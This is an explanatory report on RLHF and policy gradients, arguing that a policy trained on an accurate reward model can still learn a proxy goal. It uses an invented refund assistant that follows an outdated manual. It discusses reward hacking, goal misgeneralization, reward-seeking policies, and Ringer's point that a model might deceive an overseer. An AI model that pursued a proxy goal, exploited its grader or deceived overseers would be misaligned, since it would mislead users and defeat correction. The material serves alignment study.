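# Why an accurate reward model need not become the trained policy's goal

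## The reward model, the policy and the question between them

A reward model is a learned function that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score. A higher score indicates a closer match to what people want. AI developers use reward models mostly to train a second network, the policy, which maps a situation (for a chatbot, a prompt) to a probability distribution over actions or replies. During training, the reward model scores the policy's behaviour, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once training ends, the policy usually acts without the reward model.

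Much of the research on reward models concerns their mistakes and how policies exploit them. Suppose instead that every score in training was right, and that the reward model would also score new situations correctly. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 that the policy could still end up pursuing something other than what the reward model rewards.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

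The best-known way to train a policy with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two replies is better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to update the language model by reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe was standard when ChatGPT appeared, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and some of them replace the reward model with an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Most of what follows applies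 to any grader, meaning anything that scores the policy's output.

Fitting the reward model takes a little mathematics. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_c$ for the reply that the human judge chose and $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected. The reward model gives a reply $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one reply to the other:

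$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable, which comes to minimizing the average of this loss over all comparisons:

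$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 when a reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole reply, so it can contain as much knowledge of the world as the policy it trains.

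With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy $\pi$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The inner average runs over replies that the current policy itself writes, a practice known as on-policy sampling. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before this stage began. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

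$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when two distributions agree and grows large when $P$ puts weight on replies that $Q$ makes very unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include this penalty in 2026, because policies that chase reward without one tend to slide into repeated text, switched languages and other nonsense.

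For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a starting policy might give a true and a false answer with equal probability, with a reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one. The best policy then gives the true answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The objective can therefore produce near-perfect behaviour on the prompts in $D$. It does not constrain the policy on prompts outside $D$, where behaviour depends on how the network generalizes.

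### A refund assistant

In an invented example used throughout, a shop trains an assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds. The reward model gives 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones, and it makes no mistakes. The assistant can read the shop's manual and the dated notices announcing changes to its rules. During training, every entry in the manual is correct and no notice contradicts it.

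An assistant earns 1 on every training question whether its goal is "say what is true" or "give the manual's answer". Researchers call the second a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere.

After launch, 5% of the manual's entries go out of date. If customers ask about all entries equally often, the truth-telling assistant would still score 1 on average, and the manual-following assistant would score 0.95. Its outdated answers are fluent and confident, and they cite the right page. The assistant is as capable as before, which distinguishes this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from an ordinary breakdown in unfamiliar conditions. The example needs the notices because without them the assistant could not learn the new rule, and a wrong answer would show ignorance rather than a different goal.

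If someone ran the reward model on a stale answer after launch, it would correctly score the answer 0. But training is over, so nobody uses that score to update the policy, and it cannot change what the policy does.

### How accurate is "accurate"?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a definition that makes the possible meanings easy to compare. Let $r_G$ be the true reward, the one that would rank replies exactly as people want. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of replies, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

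$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. This share depends on which prompts and pairs are included.

Published accuracy figures for reward models mostly come from held-out comparisons, which are pairs of replies similar to those the model was trained on but not included in its training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder version of such a test from 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the more than 100 reward models they tested averaged 84.1%, but it scored 66.3% on prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without a certain letter. *Skywork-Reward-V2*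 (2025), the report from that model's developers, found that it agreed with human judges on 81.2% of a private set of comparisons, and that a smaller model in the same series agreed on 71.0%.

A more demanding standard is accuracy on the policy's own training samples. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's replies to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that a benchmark made of other prompts and other systems' replies can be misleading about the reward model's accuracy on those samples. "The rewards were right" should refer to accuracy on the training samples, and the refund reward model is fully accurate in this sense.

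By the most demanding standard, an accurate reward model ranks every pair of replies correctly in every situation, including situations that arise only after launch. Nobody has built such a model, and no finite test could certify one. It is still useful to assume one exists, because if a policy can go wrong even under that model, then improving reward models cannot be the whole remedy. The reward model in the refund case meets this standard, since it remains right about the 5%.

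An accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly. Malik and colleagues found that picking the top reward model on their benchmark does not guarantee the best policy, and that results can drop considerably when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Accuracy measures only whether replies are ranked correctly, so a reward model that scores good replies just slightly above bad ones can be perfectly accurate yet give the policy very little signal to learn from. Both results concern how well or how fast a policy learns, which is a milder problem than learning a different goal, and neither shows that a policy will do the latter.

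### Reward hacking is a different failure

Reward hacking here means that the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Typical cases, according to Lambert, include replies that are long and sound confident without being more helpful, and strings of rare words that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model's training. The training score typically keeps climbing while the real quality of the replies peaks and then declines. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve this problem, because a learned reward is always an approximation to some extent. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) used formal methods to reach the compatible conclusion that a stand-in for the true reward has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize.

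The two failures can look identical to a customer. Suppose the shop had used a sloppier reward model that gives 1 to any answer quoting a page of the manual. The resulting assistant would also give out stale refund rules. We can tell the cases apart by scoring the bad answer with the reward model used in training. The sloppy reward model gives it a 1, so the failure is reward hacking and the reward model needs repair, whereas the accurate one gives it a 0 and needs no repair.

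Many writers on AI safety describe this division using terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained network uses. A reward model that is accurate everywhere largely solves the outer problem. The inner problem, strictly defined, arises only for networks that search internally for good options, which the refund assistant might not do. A broader concept, the "reward-result gap", does fit the assistant. Hubinger and colleagues take it from earlier work by Leike and colleagues, and it means the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an ideal observer would infer from the trained system's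 behaviour.

Real systems can have both failures at once. Reward hacking is probably easier to notice, because the unwanted behaviour already appears during training.

### What it means for a policy to have a goal

Saying that a network "has a goal" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement in this area comes from switching between these meanings.

A goal can be a description that predicts behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as having beliefs and aims in order to predict what it will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this stance increasingly useful for AI agents, while noting that "goal" still lacks a precise mathematical definition. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar idea, the "behavioural objective", which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They also note that without further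 conditions any object trivially has such an objective, since even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

A goal can also be a represented target, something inside the network that its computations use to choose between options. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, while it navigated small mazes towards a goal square. They could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, showing the model's position and the goal's. This is some evidence for a represented target, though the prompt stated the target outright.

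Finally, a goal can be a motive, the reason the system acts. An assistant may tell the truth to help the customer, or because it expects somebody to check. Turner (2025) observes in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that different motivations can produce identical behaviour and that no test yet reliably distinguishes them. Even a written train of thought that mentions reward does not settle which motivation the system has.

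From here on, "goal" is meant in the predictive sense, as the outcome that best predicts what a competent policy does across situations, including new ones. It need not be written anywhere in the network. The definition specifies a competent policy because failure alone is weak evidence of what an agent's goal is. As Arghal and colleagues stress, an agent that keeps missing a target may simply lack the ability to reach it. Including new situations rules out the bottle cap. It also means the two refund assistants count as different before any manual entry has changed, because they would act differently if one did.

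*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises attempts to measure goal-directedness, arguing that it is only a measure of how well some formal model fits a system and not an objective property. Fit is enough for the purposes of this report, although relying on it means that goals come in degrees. In one of the maze experiments, for example, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in mazes that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. "Reaches the goal square" describes this agent very well, and "reaches the goal square but sometimes goes after the key" describes it slightly better.

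Saying that the assistant has the manual goal helps us predict what it will do in cases nobody has looked at. Someone who has watched it repeat three stale entries, with the correcting notices in plain view, can predict that it will repeat the fourth and that more notices will not help. This makes the description useful even though one might call the definition circular, since "it has the manual goal" now means little more than "it would follow the manual when the manual is wrong".

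### Why this matters for value learning

Value learning is the project of making AI systems act well by having them learn what people value from people's choices and judgments. This learning is hard because human values are complicated and people disagree about them, and the figures above suggest that reward models still get many ordinary comparisons wrong. But even a function that ranked outcomes just as people would want on careful reflection would only evaluate outcomes, and its owners would still need an agent to act. If they made one by training a policy on the function's scores, the policy would be a separate network from the one that correctly models human values, and they would face the refund problem on a larger scale.

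It would also not be enough for the policy to know what people value. The manual-following assistant might well answer correctly if a customer asked which entries the latest notices had overturned, but it does not use that knowledge when answering refund questions. *Math for AI safety* illustrates how much depends on the goal, as distinct from the skill, with the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb.

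Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They write that even with a perfect grader, a policy that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards could misgeneralize where grading is absent or no longer influences the policy.

The argument for taking this seriously has five premises. Its conclusion is only that an accurate reward model *need not* produce a policy that pursues what the reward model scores. Policies trained on accurate rewards may often turn out fine, and how often is an empirical question.

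1. **Reward scales weight updates and is not copied into the policy.** When the refund assistant gives a true answer, the score of 1 determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. The rule by which the reward model arrived at the 1 stays in the reward model.

2. **The policy acts without consulting the reward model.** Hubinger and colleagues put it this way: after training, a network's direct output "no longer depends on the base objective", which is their name for whatever the training process selected for. The premise is about ordinary trained policies. A system that runs its candidate answers past the reward model before replying falls outside it.

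3. **The reward model judges only what the policy tries.** It may hold the right score for every conceivable answer, but an answer that the policy never produces in training never gets a score, and so that score never affects the weights.

4. **Several goals earn equal reward in training.** "Say what is true" and "say what the manual says" both score 1 on every training question. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red; "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn it exactly the same.

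5. **Which of these goals the policy learns depends on more than the reward model's accuracy.** An accurate reward model gives the two refund goals identical scores throughout training, so it cannot be what decides between them. Something else has to, such as the choice of training questions, the habits the network brought from earlier training, or the fact that looking up one manual entry is less work than checking it against a pile of notices.

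## What a policy gradient update does with the reward

The first premise, that reward scales weight updates and is not copied into the policy, follows mostly from calculus. The algorithms that made RLHF popular were policy gradient algorithms. This family includes REINFORCE, from 1992, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a variant of which OpenAI used for its early chat models. These algorithms differ in many details but share one basic rule for changing the weights.

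### Deriving the update

Take a single prompt $x$, and let $\theta$ now stand for the policy's weights. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy acts like a deduction from the reward, so it can stay out of the formulas. The policy's average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Developers want the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. The score of a given reply does not depend on the policy's weights. Only the probabilities do, so

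$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can add this up over every possible reply. The way round is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams. It turns the sum into an average over replies that the policy itself writes:

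$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Developers can therefore sample a reply, score it and take a step, with $\alpha$ as the step size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the sampled reply more likely. It depends on the policy and the reply, not on the reward model. The update multiplies this term by the reward, so a large positive reward produces a large step towards the sampled reply, a negative reward produces a step away from it, and a reward of zero produces no step.

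The reward model may have billions of weights, but it passes on only one number for each reply it scores. In the refund shop, where scores are 0 or 1, that is at most one bit. The policy does not receive this number as an input. When the assistant answers the next customer, its weights are slightly different, but it reads only a question, a manual and some notices.

A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Lambert notes that algorithms without a value network give every token in the reply the same credit. Suppose the assistant reasons in writing before it answers, looking up the manual and then glancing at the notices. A score of 1 makes the lookup, the glance and the wording all more likely. Over many samples, the updates cancel out for habits that appear equally often in good and bad replies, but habits that always accompany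 a good reply are reinforced whether or not they made it good.

The derivation also holds for an agent that acts over many steps. The terms describing how the environment responds drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights either.

### A policy with two replies

A simple example has two replies, A and B, and a policy with a single weight $\theta$, where $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$. Reply A earns a reward of 1 and reply B earns 0. At $\theta = 0$, the policy picks A half the time, and the derivative of $\log \sigma(\theta)$, which is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, equals 0.5. If the policy samples A, the update adds the product of the step size, the reward and this derivative to $\theta$. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ becomes $1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the probability of A rises to 0.62. Sampling A again adds 0.38 to $\theta$ and raises the probability to 0.71.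 Sampling B leaves $\theta$ unchanged because its reward is 0.

After the two steps, the policy consists of one number, 0.88, that makes A more likely. This number doesn't contain the reason for A's score, or even the score itself, since a reward of 2 with half the step size would have produced exactly the same policy.

Adding 10 to both rewards makes the individual steps wild but leaves their average alone. Subtracting 0.5 from both leaves it alone too:

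| Rewards for A and B | Change in $\theta$ after sampling A | Change in $\theta$ after sampling B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

This holds for any policy. *KL for a KL* (2026) proves it in one line, using the fact that probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

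Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update, because the constant is multiplied by the expected gradient of the log-probability, which is zero. The expected update therefore depends only on the differences between rewards. Practitioners use this by subtracting a baseline from each reward, such as the average score of several replies to the same prompt. In the last row of the table, the baseline is 0.5, and the step is the same whichever reply is sampled.

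In practice, a constant shift in the reward can fail to cancel out of the expected update. Large training systems often use one piece of software to write the replies and another to update the weights, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same reply. Engineers correct for the mismatch by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, usually capping the ratio to keep training stable. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that with capped ratios, a constant shift in the reward changes the expected update.

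In an exaggerated case, the policy in training picks A half the time, but the software that writes replies picks it only a quarter of the time. The correct ratios are 2 for A and 2/3 for B. If the ratios are capped at 1 and the rewards are 11 for A and 10 for B, the average change in $\theta$ is −1.125, which pushes the policy towards B, the worse reply. Han and Hu fix this by centring the estimate, so that it measures how the reward and the push vary together. The fault is an estimation error and doesn't give the reward model's judgments a new way into the policy.

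### Turner's two claims

Alex Turner built an argument on this mechanism in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. His example is a choice between getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any and eating pizza with no reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not build an explicit model to predict the results of actions.

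The essay makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is about what reward is. A utility function represents how good outcomes are, but Turner argues that reward is a schedule of reinforcement that shapes the network. He holds that this is true of any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. His clearest example of rewards that do not represent what developers ultimately want is reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards for intermediate steps.

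The derivation supports most of this, but $r(x,y)$ has two roles. In the objective $J$, it ranks replies by how good the developers consider them, and in the update it is a multiplier. The result about constants does not favour either description, since adding a constant to a utility function in decision theory also leaves its meaning unchanged. The safer claim is that the ranking is part of the developers' objective and that an update does not give the policy that ranking.

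Turner's other claim is a prediction about motives. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. An update makes the policy more likely to do the kind of thing it just did in that kind of situation.
2. Early in training, the processing behind rewarded actions is about the task. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin is processing trash and bins.
3. Training therefore strengthens task-directed decision-making first.
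4. An agent that later understands its own training will foresee that chasing reward would change what it pursues. It will avoid doing so, because an agent with changed aims would no longer get the trash put away.
5. So reward will probably not become the main thing the agent pursues, though it may become a weaker, secondary one.

Turner's original essay claimed, as the first step, that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The gradient most changes the weights that most affect the probability of the reply, and these need not be the weights that contributed most to producing it. This weakens the link between the second step and the third.

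On the second step, Turner asks why an agent early in training should be thinking about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it is cleaning. One answer is that reward accompanies the updates in every task, while the blue walls are in only one room. Turner partly accepts this. He writes that if training covers many kinds of task, such as mazes and sonnets, many of them could strengthen reward-related thinking, while each task-specific habit is supported only by its own task. But he adds that thinking about reward is still only one way to produce the rewarded actions.

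The fourth step is the most speculative. In the comments on the essay, Jacob Cannell objected that it requires an agent that can predict the effects of its own updates but doesn't use that ability to collect more reward, which he found an odd combination. Turner replied that people recognised vices as traps long before anyone knew about reward circuitry in the brain. This is a fair analogy for a creature that already has other aims, but weak evidence about neural networks. The five-premise argument about accurate reward models does not depend on the fourth step.

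### Selection without incentive

Sam Ringer's December 2022 essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates Turner's point by describing reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentive. People often compare it to training a dog with biscuits, where the dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting brings them. Ringer instead imagines asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit." Similarly, a network acts, a separate procedure scores what it did, and the network starts the next episode with slightly different weights and no memory of the last.

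Practitioners sometimes use shorthand that describes a model as pursuing reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that cannot yet solve its mathematics problems but can easily put a number in a box. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the book explains that the reachable reward is "the one the model will chase". The policy gradient update offers another explanation. The sampled replies contained many boxes and hardly any right answers, so boxing received nearly all the reinforcement. Both explanations predict the same training curves, but they predict different behavior if the weights are frozen and boxes are no longer rewarded. A policy that sought reward would have a reason to stop drawing boxes once it learned of the change, while a policy with a strengthened habit would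 continue.

Ringer's comparison to breeding is limited because a breeder picks from a population, while gradient descent alters one network in small steps, so the result depends heavily on where the network starts. The refund assistant could have a goal concerning refunds even though it never sees a customer's money arrive. Similarly, the fact that a model never sees the reward does not support Ringer's claim that any goal it learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward. Ringer also allows that training could select for a model that pursues some internal measure closely correlated with a human overseer's score. Such a model could deceive the overseer to do well by that measure.

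### Systems that do represent reward

People who object to the slogan "reward is not the optimization target" point out that many reinforcement learning systems contain predictions of reward, and some act on them. PPO trains a second network, called the value function or critic, alongside the policy. Lambert describes it as an additional copy of the model that predicts, at each point in a half-written reply, how much reward is still to come. Training then replaces the raw reward with the advantage, which is the difference between the reward earned and the reward predicted. In the two-reply example, a critic would first learn the value 0.5, and using it would give the last row of the table.

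A PPO system does hold a learned representation of reward while it trains, in its critic. The critic estimates how well the current policy tends to do from a given point in a reply. It does not store what the reward model bases its scores on. The policy chooses the tokens, and deleting the critic would not change the reply it writes. In some designs the two networks share layers, so the policy might come to use features that predict reward.

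Other algorithms use reward predictions to choose actions. Q-learning trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. We can reasonably describe such an agent as pursuing predicted reward, but its predictions come from training and can be wrong. A refund assistant trained this way would have learned to predict a reward of 1 for quoting the manual, and it could still predict 1 for quoting an outdated entry that the reward model scores 0. A system that checks the true reward while it acts, as a chess program does when its search reaches checkmate, is using explicit search, which Turner's claim does not cover.

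A harder objection is that an ordinary policy gradient can produce a policy that responds to reward. On a slot machine with two arms, where only the left one pays, a network with no inputs learns to pull left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the arms, it pulls left forever. A second network has a memory, receives the reward from each pull as an input, and trains on machines whose arms sometimes swap. If someone freezes this network's weights and swaps the arms, it pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches to the other.

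Two papers from 2016 describe systems of this kind. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the agent's inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. After training, the network's activity carries out its own reinforcement learning procedure, which can differ greatly from the one that set its weights. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues also fed rewards into a recurrent network, which performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms on small problems it had not seen before.

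For agents that observe their reward, "gets reward" may well be the best short prediction of what they do, so the claim that a policy never receives the reward is true only of some reinforcement learning designs. A chatbot trained by RLHF normally sees no scores when it answers. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results is an intermediate case, since passing the tests may be what earned it reward in training.

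Model-free training can also produce planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They decoded plans from its internal activity, then altered that activity to confirm that the plans influenced its moves. The agent also played better with extra time to compute, and its procedure resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once. The result does not show whether the agent plans to put the boxes in place or to earn the reward, because in Sokoban the same plan does both.

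### Selection pressure towards reward

Even if no update copies reward into the policy, training might still favour policies that aim at reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the discussion under Turner's essay that when a system understands the world well, a rule like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to get more reward than a rule like "try to complete the task". Gradient descent should then come to favour the first rule.

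Turner's essay had anticipated the general form of this objection with an analogy to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly do not pursue it. Selecting for something is therefore not enough to get a creature that aims at it. Christiano thought the human case was weak evidence, because human brains do a lot besides search for policies that earn high reward.

Steven Byrnes suggested that an agent might come to want task completion before it encountered any case where reward and the task diverge. Christiano answered that this requires the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". We assume that condition here. If every training score is right and the policy cannot tamper with the scoring, an assistant that aims at true answers earns the same reward as one that aims at high scores, so training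 favors neither. When the reward model makes mistakes, as real ones do, Christiano's argument applies again, because a policy that anticipates the mistakes can earn more than an honest one, which is reason enough to want an accurate reward model.

Wei Dai offered a more mechanical story in the same thread. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input notices that the reward changes with its behaviour and considers trying to raise it. Any small change that makes the agent favour this idea would raise its expected reward, so the gradient should point in that direction. Quintin Pope replied that there is no such gradient if the agent never tries acting on the idea. Matthew Gray thought there would still be one if some weight in the network already controls how hard the agent tries to get reward.

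Turner's answer was that simpler habits may have used up the available gradient by then. In the two-reply example, for instance, the average update is $\pi(A)\,(1-\pi(A))\,(r_A - r_B)$, which is 0.25 when the policy picks A half the time and 0.01 when it picks A 99% of the time. Once a habit reliably secures the reward, the updates do little to replace it with a different reason for doing the same thing. But this protects whichever habit comes first, whether it is reward-directed or task-directed.

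Researchers also select algorithms by comparing the reward that the resulting policies earn and dropping the algorithms that do badly. In this sense reward is a target, and Richard Ngo proposes distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's. Repeated training and selection may be a powerful optimizer of measured reward, which is a good reason to expect high scores on whatever the researchers measure. But this process cannot distinguish between policies that score the same, such as the truth-telling and manual-following refund assistants.

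### Policies that already know about training

Turner's prediction assumes that a policy begins without thoughts about reward. This is doubtful for current language models. Before reinforcement learning starts, they have learned from text that includes descriptions of graders, reward models and RLHF, so they can already have the concept of reward. Turner mentioned in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in ways he had not tried to analyse.

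The update rule treats thoughts about reward like any others. Suppose the refund assistant sometimes reasons "the grader will want the current rule, so check the notices" and at other times "the customer needs the current rule, so check the notices". Both lead to a true answer and a score of 1. Training strengthens each in the contexts where it occurs, and whichever is more common at the start gets more reinforcement. Whether current models reason about graders this way has to be measured, because the derivation is compatible with either result.

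Byrnes suggested changing Turner's claim that "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to say that it "won't necessarily" try. The mechanism supports this weaker claim, because a policy gradient multiplies each adjustment to the policy by a score, which doesn't guarantee that the policy's goal will be either what the scores measure or the scores themselves. Either goal could still develop if the network starts out deciding in the relevant way and doing so keeps earning reward.

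## Trained policies and explicit search against a reward model

The argument's second premise, that the policy acts without using the reward model, is true of only some systems. Developers can train a policy with an accurate reward model and then turn the reward model off, or they can keep it running and use its scores to choose which reply each customer gets. Depending on the setup, the same reward model can lead to different answers about the same outdated refund rule.

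### Solving each problem and learning to answer

Suppose the task on a prompt $x$ is to find the reply with the highest score:

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r(x,y).$$

Direct optimization means working on this problem afresh for each prompt. For text, this is usually done by explicit search, in which the system generates candidate replies, scores them with the reward model and chooses among them by score.

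Amortized optimization moves the work into training. Developers take a network $f_\theta$ that maps a prompt straight to a reply, and look for weights that do well on average over the training prompts $D$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, r(x, f_\theta(x)) \,\big].$$

The maximum in the first formula is over replies to one prompt, while the maximum in the second is over weights, and developers compute it once for all the training prompts together. This is called amortized optimization because it spreads the large amount of computation used in training over later answers, which each take little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a model of handwritten digits, in which the trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same batch from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

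Amos calls a model fully amortized if it does not access the objective, and semi-amortized if it does, typically to improve its answer over several rounds. He classes the usual reinforcement learning policies as fully amortized, and finds it remarkable that such models often succeed "without ever accessing the objective of the optimization problem after being trained". This restates the second premise in terms of optimization.

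Changing the objective after training shows whether a system uses it when choosing actions. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary policy networks for simulated robots with networks that also receive feedback from a value estimate while choosing an action. In one experiment, they trained a network of the second kind with one value estimator, then swapped in another, and the network immediately matched the performance of an agent that used the new estimator. An ordinary policy network cannot respond to such a swap because the objective affects it only through training.

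The refund shop could run the same test. It might decide after launch that answers must be shorter than fifty words, and edit the reward model to match. A system that searches with the reward model will then start choosing short answers immediately, but the trained assistant will keep writing long ones until somebody retrains it.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as internalizing the reward signal in the model's parameters, encoding "instincts" for later use. "Instincts" fits better than "internalizing" because no update copies the reward model's scoring function into the policy.

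### What the penalized objective asks for

With RLHF's penalty for drifting, the best policy for a prompt is the reweighted version of the starting policy described earlier. As a formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calls this a tilted distribution and credits Korbak and colleagues with pointing out, in 2022, that it is the optimum. To check this, write each reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect the logarithms. For any policy $\pi$ this gives

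$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. Making the left side as large as possible therefore means bringing $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$. Averaged over the training prompts, RLHF comes to minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

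The policy learns to imitate $\pi^*$ on the prompts in $D$. $\pi^*$ is also defined for every other prompt, since it can be computed from the reward model's scores there, but the training objective does not include those prompts.

The amortization gap is the value lost by using a trained network instead of optimizing separately for each problem. Marino and colleagues express it as an inequality in which the network's policy achieves at most the objective value of the best policy for that state. By the formula above, the gap on a prompt equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, provided the policy can represent any distribution over replies.

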